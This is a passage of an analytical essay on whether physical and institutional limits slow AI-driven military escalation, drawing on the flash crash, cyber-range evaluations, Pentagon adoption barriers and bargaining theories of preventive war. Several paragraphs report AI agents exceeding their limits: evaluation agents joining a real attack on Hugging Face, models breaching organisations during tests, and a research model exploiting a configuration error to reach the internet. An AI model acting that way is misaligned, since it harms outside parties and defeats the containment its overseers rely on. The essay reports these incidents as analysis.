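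At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Trading in individual shares was still disrupted because many firms' systems had stopped trading when prices moved too sharply. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from where they had been moments before, some at a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled those trades. Most prices had returned to reasonable levels by about 3:00.

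The inquiry may have missed part of the cause. In 2015 American authorities charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and in 2016 he pleaded guilty to placing such orders on the day of the crash and on many other days. Nobody disputes how fast the crash was, though, and it needed no new equipment because the computers were already installed. Each followed rules that looked reasonable to its owner.

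The analogy with war holds best if rivals let automated systems respond to each other's movements. A system that raises its alert level whenever the other side's rises could drive a spiral, much as the selling program did by selling more when trading volume rose. Two air defence networks or drone swarms might behave like this in a contested area, particularly if their owners had never tested them against each other.

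The analogy is weaker on how the crash ended, because a military version would be harder to stop and to reverse. All the contracts traded on one exchange, which could halt trading for everyone at once, and no one has comparable authority over hostile armies. The exchanges could also cancel bad trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike.

War should be safer in another respect. High-frequency traders have to act within milliseconds or lose money, so they can't have a person approve each trade. Most military decisions are less urgent, and a government can usually choose to wait. The flash crash is good evidence that automated systems can spiral within minutes once people connect them in this way, but not that governments will connect them.

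### Attacks that use only computers

Cyberattacks need even less new equipment than missile strikes, because the attacker's computers and the target's network already exist. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, measures how far AI systems can get through a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14.

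In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The human hours measure how difficult the attack is, not how fast the AI carried it out.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. In an earlier study of seven models, the institute found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million let the models get up to 59 percent further. So compute limits such attacks, but an attacker can raise that limit by renting more.

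The simulated network had no active defenders, and the AI faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real bank or power company would be harder to attack, though many organisations have weaker defences than a bank. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation joined a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

A group of that size would need very little electricity. Assume that each of 1,200 agents uses one AI chip, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Together they would draw

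1,200 × 1.4 kW = 1,680 kW, or about 1.7 megawatts.

Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. The agents would use less than 0.2 percent of that.

The figure of one chip per agent is an assumption. A large model may need eight or more chips to hold it, although those chips can then serve many agents at once. Even if every agent needed eight chips to itself, the group would draw about 13 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the site's capacity. A shortage of power or chips might well delay the next generation of AI, but it would not stop an attack by existing agents.

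### Starting a war and keeping it going

Physical limits matter much more once fighting has begun, because wars use up weapons faster than factories make them. If a side has S interceptors, fires u a day and receives p new ones a day, its supply lasts

S ÷ (u − p) days.

Suppose one side starts with 500 interceptors and fires 10 a day. Without any production, they last 50 days. A factory that makes 96 a year, the capacity Lockheed Martin gives for THAAD, adds about one more day. Ten times that output would make them last 68 days. To keep firing at that rate indefinitely, the side would need 3,650 a year, or 38 times the factory's capacity.

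Even a very large industrial advantage may matter little in the first month of a war and a great deal in the second year. In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), Seth Jones of CSIS reported that the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within the first week of the think tank's Taiwan war games, which had human players. The United States has since ordered more, but if it ran out that early in a real war, it would have to fight the rest of the war with other weapons.

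Allies can sometimes supply a country at war faster than factories can. In October 1973 Israel ran short of ammunition within days of the Egyptian and Syrian attack, and the United States flew in about 22,000 tons of supplies from its own stocks over the following month. Israel did not have to wait for new production, but such help is possible only while an ally has stocks to spare.

Damage also takes time to repair, and how long depends on what the attacker broke. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the power companies restored it within six hours, partly by sending staff to operate the switches by hand. Russian missiles and drones have done far more lasting damage to the Ukrainian grid since 2022, because they destroy transformers and turbines. Recovery from an attack on AI would vary in the same way. A company can restore a hacked data centre from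 backups, but a country that lost its only advanced chip plant would need years to build another.

Hackers can also run short of weaknesses to exploit, because defenders often fix a weakness after someone uses it. AI may affect this supply more than it affects missile production, since finding another weakness takes skilled work and compute but no new factory. AI systems can do that work, though they can also help defenders find and fix weaknesses.

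Long wars therefore come to depend on production, and a government that wants to conquer and hold territory will probably need production even if it wins the first battles. Occupying a country takes vehicles, fuel and either soldiers or a great many robots, often for years. So the fourth premise is still fairly strong for domination by conquest.

This gives much less protection against nuclear war, which could kill more people in an hour than most wars do in years, using only existing missiles. Shortages could even make nuclear war more likely. During the Cold War, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if its conventional defences in Europe were failing. A government that is running out of interceptors and shells, and expects no more for a year, may face the same choice.

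## How institutions slow or speed escalation

A government that is short of missiles still has to decide whether to fire the ones it has left. Laws, procedures and habits affect how long that decision takes. They also affect how fast a military build-up goes, because an army has to buy, test and learn to use a new weapon after it is invented.

### Why adoption can lag behind invention

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest case that such delays set the pace. It separates inventing AI methods and making products from the slower work of getting people to use those products and reorganise around them. One example is a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals could discover this only by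 using the program, and more chips would not have helped them find out sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

They largely leave military AI aside, though, and armies have enemies who punish slowness. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied armed forces in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet older militant groups with established methods were slow to adopt it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and reorganisation, and few navies have mastered them.

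Shortages of chips and metals make weapons more expensive, but they don't make it harder to reorganise an army. So a leading power could have plenty of hardware and still lose its advantage to a poorer rival that is less attached to old methods.

### Eight barriers in the US military

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, builds on this theory. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. His main case is autonomous drones, which can navigate and act without a pilot.

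He describes eight barriers. He does not sort them into physical and institutional ones, but his examples suggest how to:

| Barrier | Example | Kind of limit | In a major war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers and batteries that good navigation needs | Physical, plus a lack of training data | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems remain |
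| Cultural inertia | The Army paired helicopters with an ageing drone until 2025 | Organisational | Gives way after early setbacks |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two offices split the purchase of one attack drone | Organisational | Speeds up quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Political and legal | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Batteries and rare earths come from China | Physical, and partly legal | Output rises, but some parts stay unavailable |
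| Testing | An unmanned helicopter needed six more years of work after its first flight | Legal and technical | Gets shorter, down to a minimum |
| Integration | Ukrainian soldiers say a drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective | Organisational | Still takes months or years |
| Oversight | Pilots wait for permission to fire | Legal and organisational | Gets faster, but people still decide |

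Only the technical and industrial barriers are mainly physical. Steckler did not measure how long each barrier delays a weapon, so counting the barriers does not show how much of the delay is physical.

The Replicator programme ran into several of these barriers. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, most of them Switchblade drones at roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause of the shortfall. The programme had no budget line of its own, so it depended on the armed services' money and contracts. Steckler also blames weak American industry, which may explain the low numbers but not a committee's decision to choose such an expensive drone.

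The Army's trouble teaming Apache helicopters with Shadow drones did not come from a shortage. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apache could handle, so units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army kept trying for more than a decade anyway. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea.

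The program for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, went much better. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. American industry can therefore move quickly when the buyer does, at least on a small scale. It is still unclear whether SpektreWorks could make LUCAS in large numbers.

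Software has spread faster than drones. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that image recognition in Maven, a targeting system, had raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. During the first 38 days of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If the official is right, Maven can process almost 15 times as many targets a day as American forces struck. The pace of strikes presumably depended on aircraft, munitions, approvals or the number of targets worth hitting. Steckler adds that the faster strikes have not led to strategic success.

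### The order to hurry

In January 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove many of these barriers by order. It issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation on 9 January, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

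In the main memorandum, the Department of War (2026) tells the armed forces to become "AI-first". It sets up seven projects, including drone swarms and AI agents that help to plan campaigns, and wants first demonstrations within six months. New commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth accepts that haste is risky, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

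A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It cannot waive field tests in realistic combat conditions, because the law requires them. But the Pentagon can still weaken the testing. In May 2025 it cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. Congress has also added binding provisions in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* compares with the memorandum's demand for speed.

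Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth also wants monthly figures on how fast the projects deploy AI. These figures could mislead him, because the Shadow programme might have looked successful by that measure even while pilots were leaving the drones behind.

The six-month deadline passed in July. In August, Steckler still described American military AI as mostly narrow tools that help people process data. The clearest successes began before the order, since Maven dates from 2017 and LUCAS won its contract in 2025. It is too early to call the strategy a failure after seven months, but the results so far show that an order from the top does not remove the barriers at once.

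### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rules can change the speed of fighting even when the weapons stay much the same. American pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s.

The main rule on AI and nuclear weapons is a political commitment from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not define control or provide for inspections. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected talks with China to cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of advanced AI, which is a broader and vaguer aim.

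The promise in the 2024 statement keeps a person in the decision but doesn't give that person more time. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent because planners designed the system for speed, so that the country could respond before incoming missiles landed. A president with six minutes to act on a warning from an AI system would still be in control under the statement.

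A person can keep a machine's error from escalating a conflict. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack, so the case doesn't show how much safety human judgment adds.

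### The pauses of 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that institutions can halt work quickly. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After its models breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

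The broadest halt began in September, after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and their use with software tools. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days later according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI did not announce that it had restarted frontier AI training until 23 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments during the pause, and fixed the flaws they found. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. They said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses.

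OpenAI chose to stop work in September and resume it in October, and it had the same chips throughout. Such a decision can halt work far faster than a shortage would, but the halt can also end within two weeks.

A short pause sets a company back only slightly. If algorithms improve threefold a year and all of a company's research stops for 11 days, the company falls behind by a factor of 3^(11/365), or about 3 percent. A year's pause would put it behind by a factor of three. The pauses of 2026 show that companies will accept a small loss after a frightening incident, but they are weak evidence about whether companies would accept a large one during a race.

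A long pause in research would also let hardware pile up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that normally spends half its compute on making AI more capable. If its compute doubles every six months, it has four times as much after a year's pause. It can then resume its old pace with an eighth of its compute and spend much of the rest on safety research. But nothing physical prevents it from spending half on capabilities again. In Gan's model, four times the compute doubles the speed of research, so it would then restart at twice its old speed.

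Gan takes the maximum delay from the AI Futures Project's guess that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted. The model includes the rival only through this limit, so it cannot show what the rival would do in the meantime.

### Pledges, the accord and the hotline

Companies have found it harder to commit to pauses in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic still paused some work that summer, but without the pledge, rivals have less reason to expect it to do so again.

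On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Neither statement mentions limits on what either country may build.

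By mid-November the US-China AI channel was still mostly an intention. Trump and Xi planned to discuss it at a summit on 18 and 19 November. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident", which might cover a stolen model, a hack or a market crash.

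Earlier crises suggest that a working channel between rival governments would help slow escalation. In October 1962 one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in translation, and the two governments set up a hotline the next year. But a channel only helps if both sides use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

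### Whether competition breaks restraint

Binder expects regulation to slow the spread of automated factories but not stop it, mainly because of competition. If one American state banned them, companies would build them in another state. If the United States and China gave them up, the two governments would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing the robots and AI.

He gives slow adoption equally little weight. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AI will be able to do all human work, and he expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Dismissing a few years of delay is reasonable in a forecast of when growth will begin, but less reasonable for a rival that wants to know how long it has to respond, because in an economy that doubles every year, a three-year delay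 makes an eightfold difference in size.

Political decisions about how much to reinvest can strongly affect how fast a country's industry grows. In the model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which assumes that plants run around the clock and construction has no delays, electricity output doubles in about 2.6 years if a country reinvests half its output, but takes almost six years if it reinvests a fifth. The paper predicts that a military race would push reinvestment very high.

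Recent experience with AI companies supports his doubts about restraint. After thousands of employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract, but other companies continued the project and Google lifted its ban on weapons work in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded.

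States have a mixed record of limiting weapons by agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. It also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. By contrast, the naval treaties that began in Washington in 1922 largely stopped battleship construction until the end of 1936, although navies built more cruisers instead.

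Physical limits probably helped the naval treaties last. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so each navy would have had time to respond if another broke the agreement. The nuclear powers could break their moratorium as soon as they had prepared a test. By this comparison, an agreement limiting new chip plants or solar fields would have a better chance of lasting than one limiting research on algorithms, which needs no new construction.

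All these precedents were easier cases than the one Binder has in mind. Battleships cost money every year, so limiting them by treaty saved money. Automated factories would pay for themselves, and a country that gave them up would fall further and further behind countries that kept them. The naval treaties are therefore weak evidence that governments could agree to forgo an industrial explosion, though they might still agree to delay one.

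### Limits that a decision can lift

Governments can remove many institutional limits quickly if they are frightened enough. The United States set up the War Production Board within weeks of the attack on Pearl Harbor and let it redirect much of American industry. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it can now do so in as little as two weeks.

A government cannot get a battery plant built in two weeks by decree, but engineers can often work around a physical limit, as Huawei did by using slower memory. In Ukraine, jamming cut the radio links between drones and their pilots, so both sides began controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables.

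Some limits that look physical are legal. One manufacturer told Steckler that it is "literally 100 times more expensive" to build drones in the United States, because the government restricts Chinese parts in weapons. The government could lift that restriction in a day, but manufacturers could then get the parts only as long as China chose to sell them.

Leaders cannot remove other institutional limits by giving orders. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukraine's best pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months, and had some crashes, before it could fly them consistently. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis of Yemen, the captain of an American warship put off installing a finished AI update because the captain did not trust it in combat.

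An enemy can suspend its procurement rules on the first day of a war. A state that needs time can more safely count on the months the enemy needs to train pilots, or on parts the enemy cannot make.

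## What rivals can know, and when they attack first

A state can rely on its enemy's shortages only if it knows about them. It also needs to know whether its own new weapons work. Better AI can help with both, but some knowledge comes only from physical tests, and rivals have good reasons to hide what they can do.

### What only a test can show

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Sean Lavelle, an engineering officer in the US Navy, asks what would limit military innovation if AI could think as well as people. A new weapon usually starts with a battlefield observation, then goes through basic science, design, prototypes, testing and manufacture. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every step. Once AI makes thinking abundant, Lavelle expects laboratories, test ranges, factories and fresh data from the front to be scarce instead.

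One of his examples is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter plane from the Second World War. Pilots reported that the early version had poor range and performed badly at altitude. Engineers then fitted a different engine, which greatly improved the plane.

The US Navy tested its Mark 14 torpedo much less. Torpedoes were expensive, so the Navy hardly ever fired one with a live warhead before the war. In combat they ran about ten feet too deep, and many that hit their targets failed to explode. The Navy took almost two years to find and fix all the faults. A more intelligent designer might have avoided some of them, but could not have been sure the torpedo worked without firing it.

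Lavelle writes that AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, but he doesn't estimate how long tests take. Such speed seems possible only for weapons that are quick to test. A Ukrainian workshop can change a drone and soon hear from soldiers whether the change helped. But Binder's solar film has to last a year outdoors, and the surest way to check is to leave it outdoors for a year. Laboratories can speed up ageing with heat and strong light, but someone still has to confirm that the film fails in the same way in the field.

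A simulation can replace a test when its builders understand what governs the result and have real measurements to check it against. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relies on computer models that it can check against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, and its weapons are close to designs it has tested. Simulation is much less reliable for a new material that nobody has measured, or when the result depends on what an enemy decides to do.

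James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, applies this to nuclear war in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse that on the real target. AI might improve simulations of the attack, but they would still depend on many assumptions, and the attacker would struggle to tell whether the forecasts were better or badly misleading. The defender could also choose some of its moves by a private coin toss, which even a superintelligent AI could not predict.

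A government can still use a weapon it has barely tested, as the US Navy did. The need for tests therefore limits how confident an attacker can be more than how soon it can act, and it does not limit the use of weapons that already have a long record.

### Data and judgment in war

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a related argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as an easy way to make predictions. A decision also requires data to predict from and judgment about which outcomes matter. As predictions get easier to make, good data and good judgment become more valuable.

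An online shop has records of millions of similar purchases and a clear goal, which is to sell more. Military commanders rarely have such good data or so clear a goal, because wars are infrequent and differ from one another, enemies hide their forces or set up decoys, and politicians and allies disagree about the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to help more with routine work such as supply than with command. They also expect enemies to attack each other's data, and they think the result will be confusion and dispute more often than a quick victory by robots.

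They wrote before ChatGPT, about systems that did little except predict. Newer systems can gather information and make plans, so the argument about judgment is now weaker. The argument about data has held up better, because an enemy can use AI to create more convincing decoys.

### Private information

Goldfarb and Lindsay mainly discuss how states fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight at all, when both sides could avoid the losses of war by making a deal first.

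Suppose A would have a 60 percent chance of winning a disputed territory in a war with B, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the territory's value by fighting. A can expect to gain 50 percent of the value from war, and B can expect 30 percent. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 percent is better for both than fighting.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to mislead. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's army chief put his country's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had just said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan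 less likely to succeed.

A lead in AI could be just as hard to prove safely. If a government showed a rival how it could break into the rival's networks, the rival could block that route. Demonstrating a new training method might help the rival copy it. Factories and power stations are much easier to see, so rivals are less likely to misjudge each other's industry than each other's software.

Fearon suspected that private information about military strength may matter less than it seems. If it mattered a lot, leaders who see a rival stand firm should sometimes conclude that it is stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often change their minds about a rival's willingness to fight.

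### Powell's condition for preventive war

The second reason is a commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has secrets. A government may attack a rival that is growing stronger because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. The rival can promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but nobody can enforce the promise. German leaders worried about Russia's growth in this way before 1914. Fearon thinks the worry made them more willing to risk war but was probably not enough to cause it.

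Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition under which a peaceful bargain must fail:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Side 1 is growing stronger. M₁ and M₂ are what sides 1 and 2 can each secure by fighting, and t is the current period. B is the total value of what they are bargaining over, now and in the future. δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one.

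The left side of the formula measures how much side 1 gains in power over one period, and the right side measures what the two sides save by not fighting. If the gain is larger than the saving, side 1 cannot offer enough to prevent an attack. It can give up everything in dispute for the current period, but it can't bind itself to keep making concessions once it is stronger. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already shown that the same condition explains a range of other conflicts, including costly coups.

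For preventive war the condition becomes simpler. Suppose war permanently destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and side 1's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ and then stay there. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, side 2 is sure to attack when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what side 2 gains by fighting now instead of later, and the right side is the cost of war.

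### Fast and slow growth compared

In a simple example, two sides start with 1 unit of capacity each, and each side's chance of winning is assumed to equal its share of the total. One side doubles its capacity every year, while the other's stays the same. After a year they have 2 units and 1, so the static side's chance of winning has fallen from 50 percent to 33 percent, and Δ is 0.167.

If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the static side gains 0.167 × 0.9 = 0.15 by fighting now. That is more than the 0.1 that war would destroy, so the static side does better by attacking.

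If the growing side doubles only every five years, it has 1.149 units after one year, and the static side still has a share of about 46.5 percent. The gain from fighting now is 0.035 × 0.9, or about 0.03, well below the cost.

The same formula shows how destructive a war must be before this motive disappears:

| Doubling time of the growing side | Static side's share after one year | Attack pays if war destroys less than |
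|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 31% of what is at stake |
| 1 year | 33% | 14% |
| 2 years | 41% | 8% |
| 5 years | 46.5% | 3% |

If physical limits lengthen the growing side's doubling time from one year to five, they can remove a reason for war, even though that side eventually pulls far ahead.

If the two sides start even, the static side can lose at most its 50 percent share. In this model, attacking is therefore never worthwhile if war would destroy a third or more of what is at stake, as a nuclear war surely would. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter that AI is unlikely to make nuclear powers invulnerable to each other, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. If he is right, a nuclear-armed follower has less to fear from falling behind than we would expect from its share of industry.

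The result also depends on how patient the two sides are. For the side that doubles in a year, Powell's full condition becomes 0.6δ − 0.45 > 0.1, where δ is how much both sides value next year's benefits relative to this year's. The condition holds only if δ is above about 0.92. Below that, the growing side could prevent war by giving up everything in dispute for one year. In Fearon's 1995 version, war causes a one-time loss instead of a lasting loss of part of the benefits, and a very patient state would attack over almost any expected decline.

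The calculation also assumes that growth stops after one year. If it continues at the slower rate, the static side's share still falls to 33 percent, but this takes five years. A patient government might prefer to attack at the beginning. The political scientist Colin Krainin showed in 2017 that long, slow shifts of power can cause war for this reason. Slow growth still helps, because it gives the growing side five years instead of one to make concessions.

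Fearon suggests that a rising state could avoid an attack by transferring some of the sources of its new strength to its rivals. States did something like this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they expected a country that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. A leader in AI might sell chips to its rival, though it would have to sell enough to significantly change the balance of power.

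### Building in full view

Slow construction also gives a frightened rival more time to attack. Chip plants and large data centres take months or years to build, cannot move, and are visible to satellites. Israel watched Iraq build the Osirak nuclear reactor and bombed it in June 1981, before it had begun operating. Iraq responded by expanding a secret uranium enrichment programme, which was harder to find.

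Visible construction doesn't always lead to an attack. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

The danger of a preventive attack may be greatest when a project takes a long time to build but shifts the balance of power suddenly once it is finished. A data centre adds nothing to its owner's power until its chips are running. If a rival expects it to produce a decisive military advantage soon after that, the rival has a long warning and a large shift to prevent. Powell's condition depends on the size of the shift, which several years of construction do not reduce.

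A strong advantage to striking first can cause the same trouble even without growth. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being attacked first lowers it by f. Powell finds that bargaining between patient states must break down if 2f(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, an f of about 6 percentage points is enough. Cyberattacks on command systems might give an advantage of this size. But Fearon doubts that leaders often reason this way. Even in July 1914, when many leaders believed strongly in attacking first, they did not conclude that one side would always have to attack.

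### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang propose using the vulnerability of data centres to keep the peace. They call the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. As *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and end with missile strikes on data centres. Expecting sabotage, states would not make the bid.

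Tight physical limits on AI make an attack on AI infrastructure more effective, so the threat of one works better and carrying it out is more tempting. If a state needs an enormous data centre to build superintelligence and would take two years to replace it, destroying the site delays the project by about two years. If better software lets the state do the same work at a few small sites, its rivals may not find them all.

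Timing is a serious weakness of attacking first, because the attack has to come before the developer finishes training the model and can copy it to other sites. Rivals would have to judge from outside how close a secret project was to success. A strike too early might start a war over a project that was going to fail. Nuclear deterrence avoids much of this problem because retaliation follows an attack, which is usually much easier to recognise than a research breakthrough.

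*Superintelligence Strategy* has drawn criticism for relying on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls that paper's idea compelling but favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sets out three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. Its owner can protect or hide it, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals a better alternative to attacking, such as openness or shared technology. These can conflict, since a state cannot both hide its data centres and be open about them. Threats to retaliate work poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to blame.

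In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND propose that the United States prepare to survive the transition whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. If data centres were easier to repair or replace, rivals would gain less by attacking them, regardless of what either side believed about superintelligence.

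### How likely is a preventive attack?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that could push leaders towards a preventive war over AI. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, reports the paper's conclusion that an attack is more likely if leaders believe AI will be very powerful. According to the newsletter, this creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how much AI could change helps leaders prepare but may also lead some to attack.

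Uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks while the danger is unclear, according to a RAND analysis summarised by Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

Researchers who share the same theory can still disagree about how likely war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's two reasons and finds a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. There is very little historical evidence on AI itself. Iran struck Amazon's data centres during a war already under way, so the strikes show that such sites are vulnerable but not that a state would start a war to destroy them.

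Two contributors to the 2025 collection disagree about whether slower progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before human-level AI arrives, when nobody knows what rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is dangerous because competitors neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel forced to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to make the state's own nuclear weapons useless. Fearon's technical doubts would not prevent such a strike if leaders did not share them.

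If Kreps is right, shortages of chips and electricity could prolong the most dangerous period. But her argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and competitors under pressure usually have more reason to keep secrets.

### Counting chips and missing software

Openness is easiest for hardware. A few companies make most advanced AI chips, and sales and customs records show where many of them go. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre. But smuggling makes any count uncertain, and the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end.

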